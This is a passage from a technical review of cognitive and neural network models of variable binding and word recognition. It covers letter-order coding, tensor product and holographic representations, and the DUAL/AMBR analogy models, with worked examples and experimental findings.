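Competition between words also explains much of the model's behaviour. A five-letter prime with two wrong letters in the middle still matches its target fairly well by the basic formula, but such primes do not speed people up. In the model this happens because the prime activates other words, which then compete with the target. This led Davis and Lupker to flash the target briefly before the prime, to give the target a head start over its competitors. With the usual method, "baonmrla" gave ABNORMAL an advantage of only 9 milliseconds, which was not statistically significant. With the new method the advantage was 40 milliseconds, and the model had predicted 30 cycles. Davis and Lupker tried the method in simulation first, so this result is better evidence for the model than a good fit to older data.

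However, none of these experiments tests whether the brain uses phases or delay lines. The simulations depend on the match formula, and any mechanism that computed the same matches would lead to the same predictions. Davis notes that the model's success as a functional account does not depend on this neural implementation being correct.

### Ordinary image networks on the same kind of test

Yin, Biscione and Bowers (2023), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Trained to Identify Words Provide a Surprisingly Good Account*, tested whether networks with no special code for letter order would show the same pattern. They used eleven networks designed to recognise objects. Seven were convolutional networks, which apply the same small feature detectors everywhere in an image and combine the results over larger and larger areas. The other four were vision transformers, which divide the image into patches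 and relate them by attention.

The researchers took networks that had already learned to classify photographs and trained them to recognise 1,000 words from 6,000 images of each, with varied fonts, sizes and letter positions. They compared the networks with data from over 900 people on 28 types of prime for six-letter words, such as "desgin", "dsign" and "igndes" for "design". They measured priming in a network as the similarity between its internal responses to the prime and to the target.

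They scored each model by Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the model's ranking of the 28 types of prime matches the human ranking exactly, and about 0 if the two are unrelated. The convolutional networks scored between 0.49 and 0.71. The spatial coding model scores about 0.66, calculated from the figures Yin and colleagues list, so the best convolutional network did slightly better than a model designed for this kind of data. The vision transformers scored only 0.25 to 0.38, although they recognised the words about as accurately as the convolutional networks. A network can therefore learn to read words without reproducing the similarities that people perceive between them.

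Convolutional networks trained only on photographs predicted priming much less well than those trained on words. The similarity of the raw images did not predict priming either. The networks trained on words were also sensitive to how much two letters look alike, which the spatial coding model cannot capture because it treats any two different letters as equally different.

The networks' worst failure was on primes such as "des", which speeds up responses to DESIGN by 26 milliseconds. The highest-scoring network rated these primes no closer to their targets than primes like "igndes", which help by only 9 milliseconds. But the spatial coding model also did badly here, predicting a gain of only 3 cycles.

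So delay lines are not necessary for this pattern of priming. The comparison provides less evidence about shifted words, because no prime had extra letters on both sides of the target, and every target was a word the networks had trained on. Yin and colleagues also warn that a network can match human data while relying on different information.

### How trained networks code letter order

In 2021, Thomas Hannagan, Aakash Agrawal, Laurent Cohen and Stanislas Dehaene trained a convolutional network on words and objects. It developed units that responded selectively to words, and removing these units impaired its reading in particular. According to Yin and colleagues, the units encode a mixture of letter pairs and letters in particular positions.

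Agrawal and Dehaene (2024), in *Cracking the neural code for word recognition in convolutional neural networks*, examined the code in more detail. They trained networks of the same design on 1,000 kinds of object and then added 1,000 written words. For each word-selective unit, they found the letter it preferred, such as O, and placed it among letters the unit did not prefer, as in "xoxx". They varied the place of the O in the string and the place of the string in the image. This distinguished units that respond to an O at a fixed point in the image from units that respond to an O in, for example, second place wherever the string is.

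In the first layer, all the word-selective units responded to a fixed point in the image. In the last layer before the output, only 3.4 percent did, while 83.1 percent responded to a letter's place in the string. Some units in the later layers responded to their letter in any position, like Davis's letter units, but these units alone could not distinguish anagrams.

The networks find a letter's place by detecting blank space. Some units in the middle layers respond to a letter with a gap next to it, such as an O with a gap on its left, which is normally a first letter. Agrawal and Dehaene call these units "space bigrams". To test this explanation, they put a gap beside a unit's preferred letter in the middle of a string, where a unit that detects the gap should still respond. Later layers combine such signals over larger areas, and the final units code a letter's place as counted from the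 beginning or the end of the word.

This is the kind of conjunctive code that Davis rejects, but it handles many of the examples that motivated the delay lines. Moving a whole word across the image does not change its code, because the gaps move with it. "Wetbrain" and "brain" have the same last five letters, so units that count from the end should respond similarly to both. One of Davis's own examples, "blackcatday", is harder because "cat" is at neither end. A code that counts from the edges would probably miss "cat", while delay lines would give it a perfect match under the basic formula.

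In a convolutional network, an early detector for the shape of an O works equally well everywhere in the image. This achieves by design what Davis achieves by making all the copies of a letter equivalent, but the built-in aid is meant for images rather than symbols. It does not guarantee that the later, position-specific units will handle a letter in a position where it never occurred in training, and researchers disagree about how serious that problem is in the recall of letter lists.

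Explaining some effects of swapped letters may not require a network trained on words. Agrawal, Hari and Arun (2020), in *A compositional neural code in high-level visual cortex can explain jumbled word reading*, modelled neurons that respond to letter shapes and add up their responses to the letters in a string. Differences between strings in this model, which does not use timing, explained people's performance in visual search and their responses to jumbled words.

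### Phase and order in human memory

Davis's neural proposal requires phases to follow the order of the letters. John Lisman and Marco Idiart had similarly proposed that in memory, neurons for successive items fire at successive phases of theta, a slow rhythm of about 2 to 8 cycles per second. Liebe, Niediek and colleagues (2025), in *Phase of firing does not reflect temporal order in sequence memory*, tested this in 16 people with epilepsy who had electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory. The participants saw four pictures one after another, kept their order in mind for about two and a half seconds, then picked the correct sequence from four options.

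While people remembered the pictures, a neuron's phase of firing, but not its firing rate, depended on whether its preferred picture had come first, second, third or fourth. However, the phases did not follow the order of the pictures. About 15 percent of neurons had phases in the same order as the pictures and 18 percent in reverse order, close to the roughly 17 percent expected by chance for each.

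Fixed delays could line up any consistent pattern of phases, even a scrambled one, as long as the word always began in the same place. But for "brain" to match inside "wetbrain", moving three places to the right must change the phase of every letter by the same amount, which does not happen when the phases are scrambled differently from neuron to neuron.

The evidence is indirect, since remembering pictures for seconds may work differently from reading a word in a quarter of a second, and the recordings did not come from the visual areas that process words. *Theta-phase dependent neuronal coding during sequence learning in human single neurons* also reports ordered phases. People learned one fixed sequence of pictures, and spikes came at earlier and earlier phases as the sequence advanced. Liebe and colleagues used a new sequence on every trial. Practice might explain the difference, but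 a reader must also be able to code the order of letters in an unfamiliar string.

Liebe and colleagues also trained ordinary recurrent networks on a similar task. Rhythms emerged during training without being built in, and an extra training term then brought them closer to the theta range. As in the human recordings, a unit's phase depended on the position of its preferred item, but in most units the phases did not follow the order of the items. This is probably because each unit's preferred item reset its rhythm, so its phase depended on when in the cycle the item appeared. This rule correctly predicted the order of phases for 56 percent of the network units and 25 percent of the recorded neurons, both better than chance. Training alone can therefore produce a phase code, although not the ordered one that delay lines need.

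## Tensor products and holographic vectors: binding by multiplication

SHRUTI and LISA mark bindings by the timing of activity. A network can instead bind a filler to a role by multiplying their patterns of activity. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, worked out this method in response to Fodor and Pylyshyn's criticism of connectionism. He wanted networks to represent structures such as sentences without giving up distributed codes.

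### A sentence in four units

Smolensky's scheme has one set of units for fillers and another for roles. A third set, the binding units, contains one unit for every pair of a filler unit and a role unit, and its activity is the product of theirs. For a filler $\mathbf{f}$ and a role $\mathbf{r}$, the result is the tensor product

$$(\mathbf{f}\otimes\mathbf{r})_{ij} = f_i\,r_j$$

To represent a whole structure, the network adds up the products for all its bindings on the same binding units:

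$$\mathbf{s} = \sum_k \mathbf{f}_k\otimes\mathbf{r}_k$$

Suppose that the lover role is $(1,0)$, the beloved role is $(0,1)$, John is $(1,1)$ and Mary is $(1,-1)$. There are four binding units, shown here as a grid with one row per filler unit and one column per role unit:

$$\text{John loves Mary} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

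$$\text{Mary loves John} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

To find the lover in the first sentence, the network multiplies the grid by the lover role. To find the beloved, it multiplies by the beloved role:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}=\text{John},\qquad \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}=\text{Mary}$$

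Applying the same two operations to the second grid gives Mary as the lover and John as the beloved. The inner product of the two grids, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding elements, is $1+1-1-1=0$. By this measure the two sentences are not at all similar, although they contain the same people and the same relation.

### When recovery is exact

Smolensky proved that a network can recover every filler exactly if each role has only one filler and the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Each role $\mathbf{r}_i$ then has an unbinding vector $\mathbf{u}_i$, whose inner product is 1 with $\mathbf{r}_i$ and 0 with every other role. In the example, the unbinding vectors are the same as the role vectors. A network can always use the role vectors themselves for unbinding, but if two roles overlap, the filler of one leaks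 into the answer for the other. Relative to the correct filler of role $i$, the filler of role $j$ appears with the strength

$$\frac{\mathbf{r}_i\cdot\mathbf{r}_j}{\mathbf{r}_i\cdot\mathbf{r}_i}$$

The fillers do not have to be linearly independent, which saves many units. Seven units that each take the value 1 or −1 can distinguish 128 fillers, so a tensor product with four role units needs only 28 binding units, compared with 512 for a simple conjunctive code. The conjunctive code is itself a tensor product, with one unit for each filler and one for each role. Smolensky showed that nearly all earlier connectionist codes for structure were special cases of the tensor product, including the letter-position code that Davis later rejected.

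Adding the representations of two sentences causes the confusion that Fodor and Pylyshyn described, since "John loves Mary" plus "Bill loves Sue" gives the same result as "John loves Sue" plus "Bill loves Mary". The network could bind each sentence to a further role, but this multiplies the number of units again. If fillers and roles have 512 units each, one binding takes 262,144 units, and binding the result to another role takes 134 million.

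### Holographic vectors

Plate (1995), in *Holographic Reduced Representations*, kept the size fixed by replacing the tensor product with circular convolution. For vectors of $n$ elements, this is

$$(\mathbf{r}\circledast\mathbf{f})_j=\sum_{k=0}^{n-1} r_k\,f_{j-k}$$

where subscripts wrap around, so that −1 means the last element. Plate pointed out that this amounts to adding up the tensor product's grid along its diagonals. In the example, each grid has two diagonals. "John loves Mary" becomes $(1-1,\;1+1)=(0,2)$, and "Mary loves John" becomes $(2,0)$. The two sentences are still different, and each takes two numbers instead of four.

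To unbind a role, the network convolves the sentence vector with the role's approximate inverse, which is the role vector with all elements after the first in reverse order. A two-element vector is its own approximate inverse. Convolving the sentence vector $(0,2)$ with the lover role gives $(0,2)$, which has an inner product of 2 with John and −2 with Mary, so John is the better match. Convolving the sentence vector with the beloved role gives $(2,0)$, which matches John and Mary equally well. The network can't identify the beloved because adding up the diagonals has destroyed that information.

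Plate's solution was to use long random vectors, with hundreds or thousands of elements. Such vectors are nearly at right angles to one another, so the unwanted terms behave like noise. Unbinding produces a noisy copy of the filler, and a separate clean-up memory compares it with every item the system knows and returns the closest. The noise grows with the number of bindings. Plate estimated that the vectors need about

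$$n \approx 4.5\,(k+0.7)\,\ln\frac{m}{30q^4}$$

elements, where $k$ is the number of bound pairs, $m$ the number of items in the clean-up memory and $q$ the acceptable probability of an error. For three pairs, 1,024 items and a 1 percent chance of error, this gives about 365 elements. With a million items it gives about 480, and with six pairs and the original 1,024 items about 660.

In a test with 512-element vectors, Plate encoded "Mark ate the fish" as the sum of a label for eating, the agent role bound to Mark and the object role bound to the fish. When he unbound the agent, the best match was Mark, with a similarity of 0.62, followed by John (0.47) and Paul (0.41), who share Mark's features as a person. The vector for the whole sentence is the same length as the one for Mark, so it can fill a role in "Hunger caused Mark to eat the fish". When Plate extracted the agent of eating from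 this longer sentence in a single operation, Mark was only a slightly better match than Paul (0.27 against 0.23). Recovering the inner sentence and cleaning it up first is more reliable but takes an extra step.

Convolution also gives the same result in either order, so the agent of an object can be confused with the object of an agent. Rearranging the elements of the two vectors differently before convolving them removes this ambiguity.

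### Holyoak and Hummel's objection

Holyoak and Hummel argue that tensor products fail their requirement of independent binding, because the code for John depends on his role. They measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. For two tensor products, the cosine is

$$\cos(\mathbf{f}\otimes\mathbf{r},\;\mathbf{f}'\otimes\mathbf{r}')=\cos(\mathbf{f},\mathbf{f}')\,\cos(\mathbf{r},\mathbf{r}')$$

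Under synchrony, a filler and its role fire together on separate units, which amounts to adding their vectors. The cosine is then

$$\cos(\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{r},\;\mathbf{f}'+\mathbf{r}')=\frac{\mathbf{f}\cdot\mathbf{f}'+\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{r}'}{\lVert\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{r}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{f}'+\mathbf{r}'\rVert}$$

With the vectors from the example, the results are:

| Bindings compared | Tensor product | Synchrony |
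|---|---|---|
| John as lover, John as beloved | 1 × 0 = 0 | (2 + 0) / 3 = 0.67 |
| John as lover, Mary as lover | 0 × 1 = 0 | (0 + 1) / 3 = 0.33 |
| John as lover, Mary as beloved | 0 × 0 = 0 | (0 + 0) / 3 = 0 |

Two tensor products are similar only if both their fillers and their roles are similar, while under synchrony either is enough. Because the cosines for fillers and roles are multiplied, two bindings also look identical when their fillers are opposites and their roles are opposites (−1 × −1 = 1). A designer can avoid this by using only non-negative activities, since no two patterns are then opposites.

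One could reply that the tensor product only has to record the bindings, since the separate filler and role vectors can represent the similarities. Holyoak and Hummel answer that even these vectors change with the role. In their example, the network multiplies three vectors, for loving, the lover and the beloved, and uses one set of units for John as lover and another for John as beloved. This criticism is fair for this kind of tensor, which Halford and colleagues used for analogies, but it does not apply to Smolensky's sums of role-filler products, where every filler uses the same filler units.

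### How much of the objection survives

In Smolensky's scheme, unbinding gives $(1,1)$ for John whether he is the lover or the beloved, so any process that works on this output will treat him the same way in both roles. The network therefore preserves John's identity, and recovering it takes only a linear operation, which ordinary connections can perform.

The objection does hold for a process that works directly on the binding units. In the example, John's pattern is in the left column when he is the lover and in the right column when he is the beloved. Training the connections from the left column does not change those from the right, which is the difficulty Marcus described.

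A designer can reduce this problem by making the roles overlap. Suppose there is a third role unit that is active for both roles, so that the lover is $(1,0,1)$ and the beloved is $(0,1,1)$. Then

$$\text{John loves Mary}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&2\\1&-1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The first two columns are the same as before. The third is the sum of John and Mary, and each contributes the same pattern to it in either role. This raises the similarity between John as lover and John as beloved from 0 to 0.5. The network can still recover both fillers exactly with the unbinding vectors $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$. But if it used the role vectors instead, each result would also contain the other filler at half strength.

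Plate similarly suggests adding the plain fillers to a sentence's holographic vector. Without them, his vectors for "John saw the fish" and "The fish saw John" had an inner product of only 0.33. The label for seeing would produce about that much by itself, so having the same participants added nothing. Plate's *Estimating Analogical Similarity by Dot-Products of Holographic Reduced Representations* discusses when the inner product does reflect similarity of structure.

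Holyoak and Hummel's claim therefore holds only in a narrower form. Multiplication does not provide role-filler independence by itself, but a designer can add it by choosing overlapping roles or by unbinding a filler before processing it. Synchrony provides it directly but must handle the bindings in turn. Unbinding has a similar limitation, because the lover and the beloved would blend if they appeared on the same filler units at once.

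Holyoak and Hummel also object that many different tensor products compress to the same holographic vector, so the original product can't be uniquely recovered from it. The two-element example shows that this can be a problem. With long vectors, the clean-up memory usually solves it, but only for items it already contains. A system could bind a new name, but would recover only a noisy copy until it had stored the name. SHRUTI has a comparable limit, since it needs a node for each new person.

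### Drama and LISA

*Integrating Structure and Meaning* (Eliasmith and Thagard, 2001) presents Drama, a model of analogy that uses holographic vectors of 512 elements. Drama compares the statements in two stories by taking the inner products of their vectors. If two statements are similar enough and have the same kinds of parts, it unbinds the parts and proposes matches between them. It then builds a network with one unit for each proposed match. Units for mutually supporting matches excite each other, units for conflicting matches inhibit each other, and the network settles on a consistent set of matches.

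ACME settles its network in the same way but includes many implausible matches. For an analogy between water flow and heat flow, ACME needed 127 units and Drama needed 35. Drama correctly matched pressure to temperature, although the water story also contained irrelevant facts about the containers' diameters.

Eliasmith and Thagard also compared Drama with children in an experiment by Dedre Gentner and Cecile Toupin. The children matched a story about a dog, a seal and a penguin to a version with other animals. The task was hardest when similar animals had different roles, for instance when a seagull took the dog's part and a walrus the penguin's. Some versions stated the causes of events, such as that the dog was reckless because it was angry. This helped older children overcome misleading similarities, but not younger ones. Drama made the following numbers of errors, with one parameter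 set to give similarity of meaning more weight for the younger group:

| Animal in the dog's part | Older, causes stated | Older, not stated | Younger, causes stated | Younger, not stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat (similar animals, same roles) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Camel (dissimilar animals) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Seagull (similar animals, different roles) | 0 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

The pattern is close to the children's, and a single parameter accounts for the difference between age groups. But the researchers chose the parameter's value for each group, so this is a possible explanation of development rather than a prediction.

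In another experiment, children could use a puzzle about a farmer to solve one about missionaries and cannibals, but not the reverse. Drama matched the two equally well in both directions, so it did not explain this result.

Eliasmith and Thagard argue that Drama is more distributed than LISA, whose upper layers are localist, and that it depends less on hand-picked features. Drama's basic vectors are random, but its designers still decided, for example, that a dog is an animal and a pet. Drama also uses one unit for each possible match, so it is not fully distributed either. They thought the matching network could use holographic vectors too, but the existing simulations already took days.

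Eliasmith and Thagard's claim that LISA can hold only one proposition in working memory is too strong, since Hummel and Holyoak also ran it with several. LISA models the limits of human memory better than Drama does. Drama solved the problem of the boys and the dogs by using structure alone and processing all the statements together, so, like ACME, it doesn't explain why people find the problem hard. Eliasmith and Thagard acknowledge that Drama does not adequately model these limits and cannot explain the effects of the order of statements.

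Drama therefore shows that holographic vectors can hold enough structure for complex analogies. It is weaker evidence that a network could perform the whole process, because a conventional program decides when to unbind a vector and which matches to add.

### Spaun

Eliasmith and colleagues later built the operations out of simulated neurons. *A Large-Scale Model of the Functioning Brain* (2012) describes their brain model Spaun, which has about 2.5 million spiking neurons. Spaun receives images of digits and other symbols and draws its answers with a simulated arm. The same model performs eight tasks, including recognising digits, recalling a list in order and completing a pattern after seeing a few examples. To remember a list, it binds each digit to its position by circular convolution and adds the results.

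Spaun shows that noisy spiking neurons can bind by convolution accurately enough to be useful. But its designers calculated most of the connection weights to produce the operations they wanted, so it does not show that a network would learn to bind this way, or that the brain does.

### Recent vector symbolic architectures

Holographic vectors belong to a family of methods, now called vector symbolic architectures, that represent basic symbols as long random vectors and build structures by binding these vectors, adding them and rearranging their elements. In one example, *Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2025) represents a small dog as the sum of "size" bound to "small" and "species" bound to "dog". The paper uses such vectors in a program for solving visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples.

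Other researchers have changed the binding operation. *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind* (2026) argues that noise limits how deeply holographic vectors can nest, and proposes binding with exactly reversible bit operations instead. Several bindings in one vector still interfere with one another, but a later step removes the interference. *Neuro-symbolic Syntactic Parsing* (2026) uses a shuffled form of circular convolution in a network designed to run a standard parsing algorithm. Its experiments use a grammar of only three words and eight rules. *Hey Pentti, We Did (More of) It!* (2025) builds a version of the programming language Lisp from such vectors.

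These systems belong to symbolic connectionism because their designers supply the binding operation. *Learning Holographic Reduced Representations with Clifford Variational Autoencoders* (2026) also relies partly on training, using autoencoders (networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it) to learn the vectors.

### Tensor products in trained networks

Ordinary units don't multiply two activities together. But if a role is fixed, its vector is constant, and a connection weight already multiplies an activity by a constant. In the first example, binding John to the lover role only means copying his pattern into the left column. Plate likewise notes that ordinary connections between two layers can convolve their input with a fixed vector. A network needs to multiply two activities only if it must choose the role as it runs. So a conventional network could, in principle, learn a tensor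 product code.

In *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* (2018), R. Thomas McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues tested whether recurrent networks learn tensor product representations without a built-in binding mechanism. They trained ordinary recurrent networks to encode sequences as vectors and reconstruct the sequences from those vectors. They then trained a second network to approximate the vectors by a sum of tensor products, with learned vectors for the fillers and the roles. The approximation was very close on artificial data, so the recurrent networks had learned to encode a sequence as roughly the sum of its role-filler bindings.

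The result was less encouraging for networks trained on sentences. McCoy and colleagues concluded that the usual training tasks might not be enough to produce robust codes for structure. Even a good approximation doesn't show that the network treats a filler the same way in every role, since a code with a separate unit for every combination of filler and role is also a tensor product.

Smolensky anticipated part of this in 1990. Some connectionists wanted to leave the representation of sentences to learning. He replied that the learning methods of the time were too weak and that, even if they improved, researchers would still need a theory to explain what the networks had learned. Researchers now also use tensor products for such explanations. *Attention as Binding* (2025) interprets attention in transformers as approximate unbinding, with queries and keys acting as roles and values as fillers.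 Smolensky has also helped to design a transformer that processes symbols.

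## DUAL and AMBR: units that are part symbolic and part connectionist

The cognitive scientist Boicho Kokinov introduced the DUAL architecture in 1994 and developed it with Alexander Petrov. It is a network of small units called agents, each of which also contains a simple symbolic program. DUAL stores each binding of a filler to a role in a labelled slot, as an ordinary computer program would, whereas SHRUTI and LISA bind by timing and Smolensky's and Plate's networks bind by multiplication.

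### Inside an agent

An agent has three parts:

- A frame of labelled slots, which hold references to other agents. The frame for a particular teapot has one slot for its class and another for the situation it belongs to.
- A symbolic processor, which can compare, store, change and send symbols.
- An activation level, which depends on the activation arriving over weighted links, as in a conventional network.

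DUAL also represents relations with agents. In the frame for "the teapot is made of metal", one slot refers to the teapot and another to the metal. The teapot's agent is the same whichever slot refers to it, so role-filler independence is built into DUAL.

An agent's activation level estimates how relevant it is to the current problem. Agents above a threshold make up working memory, and the rest are dormant. The more active an agent is, the faster its processor runs. Petrov and Kokinov (1999), in *Processing Symbols at Variable Speed in DUAL*, explain that they wanted a system to explore many possible solutions in parallel but devote most of its computation to the promising ones. Douglas Hofstadter's programs do something similar by keeping small pieces of code in a central pool and picking them at random, with a bias towards urgent ones. DUAL has no central pool, because each agent's speed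 depends on its own activation.

### The energy rule

Petrov and Kokinov treat activation as power and symbol processing as work. Each step has a cost $C$, and each processor has an efficiency $\eta$, the share of its energy that goes into useful work. The efficiency is close to 1 for highly practised tasks and low for new ones. A step that starts at time $t_0$ finishes at the time $t$ when the accumulated activation reaches $C/\eta$:

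$$\int_{t_0}^{t} a(\tau)\,d\tau = \frac{C}{\eta}$$

If the activation $a$ stays constant, the step takes $C/(\eta a)$ time units.

Their sample program prepares an item, checks it, works on it if the check succeeds, and cleans up. At an efficiency of 1, the steps finish at these times:

| Step | Cost | Finished, activation 0.5 | Finished, activation 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
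| Check | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Work | 2.5 | 6.4 | 3.2 |
| Clean up | 0.1 | 6.6 | 3.3 |

If the check fails, the program skips the long third step and finishes at time 1.6 or 0.8. Halving the efficiency would double all these times.

Activation can also change while a step is running. If it is 0.5 for the first two time units and 1.0 after that, the whole program takes 4.3 time units. If it drops below the threshold even briefly, the agent stops and loses its intermediate results. An idle agent cannot save up energy to run faster later.

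### Heating milk in a teapot

AMBR (Associative Memory-Based Reasoning) is a model built on DUAL that, like LISA, solves problems by analogy. In one of its problems, the goal is to heat milk that is in a teapot, and there is a hot plate nearby. AMBR's memory contains general concepts, such as milk and liquid, and episodes about particular things, such as the water in an earlier problem.

The designers code the new problem by hand and connect its agents to a source of activation. Activation spreads from the agent for this particular milk to the concept "milk", and from there to more general concepts. Each particular thing also sends out a marker, a symbolic message that carries its name, and the concepts pass the marker upwards. Petrov and Kokinov's log of one run gives the following times:

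| Concept | Enters working memory | Receives the milk's marker |
|---|---|---|
| Milk | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Beverage | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Dairy product | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Liquid | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Food | 0.56 | 0.88 |

"Beverage" and "dairy product" become active at almost the same time, but the marker takes much longer to reach "dairy product". The branch through "beverage" leads to "liquid", which gets extra activation because the problem also contains a teapot, and teapots hold liquids.

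Activation reaches the water from the earlier problem, and the water's marker arrives at "liquid" at 1.34. At 1.58 the "liquid" agent detects that it holds one marker from the new problem and one from memory. This creates a new agent to represent the hypothesis that the milk corresponds to the water. A rival hypothesis, that the milk corresponds to some bread, forms more slowly because the agents on that route are less active.

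Hypotheses also produce other hypotheses. If AMBR matches "the milk is in the teapot" to "the water is in the pot", it then proposes that the milk corresponds to the water and the teapot to the pot. If one of these hypotheses already exists, it gains a second justification and more support. According to *AMBR Mechanisms*, consistent hypotheses excite each other, and rival hypotheses about the same thing inhibit each other. At regular intervals, the most active rival gains rating points and the others lose them. A hypothesis that leads for long enough becomes a winner, while one with a low rating and low activation disappears. Unlike ACME, which considers every possible match, AMBR creates only the matches it has found some reason for.

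The version in *Overview of a Run* stops at this point. It can match the milk to the water, but it has no mechanism for transferring the old solution, so it does not work out how to heat the milk.

### Retrieving and mapping at the same time

Most models of analogy retrieve an old episode first and then map it to the new problem. AMBR does both at once, which is possible because it retrieves the episode piece by piece. In *Mapping and Access in Analogy-Making*, Petrov and Kokinov (1998) tested whether running the two processes together makes a difference.

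In one test, AMBR had to predict what happens when a cold ice cube is in a glass of Coke. Its memory had about 500 hand-coded agents and eight episodes about heating and cooling. In one episode, a hot immersion heater in a cup of water makes the water hot. This episode has the same structure as the problem but different objects. In another, an ice cube on a glass in a fridge becomes cold, so the objects are similar but the structure is different.

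They ran the program once normally and once with mapping switched off until retrieval was complete. In the normal run, it chose the immersion heater episode and matched the heater to the ice cube, the water to the Coke, and the high temperature to the low one (section *Simulation Experiment Method*). This mapping could support the inference that the Coke will become cold. In the other run, it chose the fridge episode, whose agents were on average about four times as active as those of any other episode. But it matched the coldness of the ice cube, which is given in the problem, to the outcome of the old episode, so the analogy was of little use.

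The fridge episode led at first in the normal run too. After about 15 time units, the immersion heater episode began to gain rapidly, and by 40 it had won. The few elements that AMBR had already retrieved from that episode fitted the problem well, so the problem's agents activated them strongly. These elements then activated more of the episode, which produced more matches.

This shows clearly how mapping can guide retrieval, but the evidence is one run of each kind on an example designed to make the two kinds differ. Petrov and Kokinov admit that the interaction would usually make no difference to the result, and that LISA could in principle show similar effects. Petrov (1998), in *A Dynamic Emergent Computational Model of Analogy-Making Based on Decentralized Representations*, reports more than 1,200 runs on various problems, some of which examine this interaction further. The Coke experiment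 also did not compare variable processing speeds with constant ones, so it does not test the energy rule.

There is some evidence that people work in a similar way. In an unpublished 1986 study, Brian Ross and Michael Sofka asked people to recall an earlier example that a test problem had reminded them of. They found that people kept using the test problem to prompt their memory throughout.

### Priming and context

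If leftover activation affects which agents are available, what a person has just been doing should affect how they solve an unrelated problem. Kokinov gave people a series of ten problems from different subjects, two of which had a hidden connection. *Interplay between Memory, Reasoning and Perception in Analogy-Making* reports that 12 percent solved the target problem without help from an earlier one. Immediately after a related problem, such as how to make tea in a glass, 44 percent solved it. After five minutes of other problems, 29 percent solved it, and after 25 minutes the rate had returned to 12 percent.

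An earlier simulation with AMBR had also predicted that irrelevant things in view would affect reasoning. Kokinov and a colleague asked people which of two springs, one with wider coils, would stretch further under the same weight. The same sheet had a picture from another problem, which they did not have to solve. A picture of a comb shifted the answers towards one spring, a bent comb shifted them towards the other, and a beam made more people say that both would stretch equally. In some cases, people did worse with an explicit hint to use the picture than with no picture.

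AMBR can represent such a picture by activating agents that are not part of the problem. However, these findings mainly support the connectionist part of the model, because any network in which activity fades gradually could show priming, even without symbolic processors in its units.

### Blended memories

A more distinctive prediction of AMBR is that part of one episode can be recalled together with parts of another. This can happen because each agent refers to its episode, but the episode has no list of all its agents. AMBR can also fill gaps from general knowledge, for instance by assuming that a bottle in an old episode was made of glass. Kokinov and Petrov (2000), in *Dynamic Extension of Episode Representation in Analogy-Making in AMBR*, contrast AMBR with LISA, which activates all the units of the winning episode together.

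In one experiment, people who had solved a problem about repairing a lightbulb with laser beams retold the older story of the doctor and the tumour. Seven of the eleven said the doctor had used laser beams, although he used X-rays in the original.

AMBR also predicts that people who solve a problem by combining two old episodes will later mix those episodes up. Kokinov and Zareva-Toncheva (2001), in *Episode Blending as Result of Analogical Problem Solving*, tested this with 33 students. The students first solved three problems: one about a murderer who had practised her victim's gestures in a mirror, the tumour problem, and one about baking three loaves in a small tin. Some days later, one group was given a problem about killing a dragon that required ideas from the mirror and tumour problems. The other group's version required ideas from the tumour and loaves problems. All the students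 then retold the original three problems.

The researchers scored blending from 0, for no statements from the other story, to 1, for equal numbers from both. The averages were:

| Stories blended | Mirror-and-tumour group | Tumour-and-loaves group |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror and tumour | 0.102 | 0.022 |
| Tumour and loaves | 0.043 | 0.056 |
| Mirror and loaves | 0.036 | 0.035 |

The difference in the first row was significant, but the one in the second row was not. Kokinov and Zareva-Toncheva point out that only 4 of the 16 students in the second group solved their dragon problem. Those four had an average blending score of 0.148, compared with 0.025 for the other twelve. This fits the theory, but four students are a very small sample and may have differed from the rest in other ways.

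The experiment is nevertheless the best evidence for AMBR in this section, because the model predicted the effect before anyone had looked for it. A simpler explanation is possible, though. Students who solved the first dragon problem retold the old stories immediately after coming up with a plan that used both a mirror and converging beams, so they may have mixed the stories up because they had just thought about both ideas together.

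### A marriage of convenience

Hummel and Holyoak grant that hybrid models have simulated important aspects of analogy, but describe most of them as a "marriage of convenience" between symbolic and connectionist parts with no natural interface. Their example is Holyoak's own ACME rather than DUAL. In ACME, a conventional program constructs the matches and then passes them to a network. Other hybrids join larger parts. For example, Jilk, Lebiere and colleagues (2008) combine ACT-R, a largely symbolic architecture, with Leabra, a neural one, in *SAL*.

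DUAL combines symbolic and connectionist processing inside every unit, or agent, and the two affect each other throughout a run. Activation determines how fast an agent processes symbols, and symbol processing creates new agents and links, which change how activation spreads. This is a good answer to the complaint that ACME hands over from symbolic to connectionist processing only once.

It is less clear that the interface between the symbolic and connectionist parts is natural. Activation determines whether a step runs and when it finishes, but not what it does. Checking a marker gives the same result at an activation of 0.5 as at 1.0, but takes longer. The designers also chose the rule that links the two parts, with separate adjustable settings for the amount of work each operation requires and an efficiency for each processor. These settings make it easier to fit human response times,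 so a good fit is less informative.

Hummel and Holyoak also object that models such as ACME have no built-in limit on working memory. AMBR does better because activation decays and only agents above the threshold can work. But its designers set the decay and the threshold, whereas SHRUTI's limit follows from the length of its cycle and the precision of its timing.

### Neurons and learning

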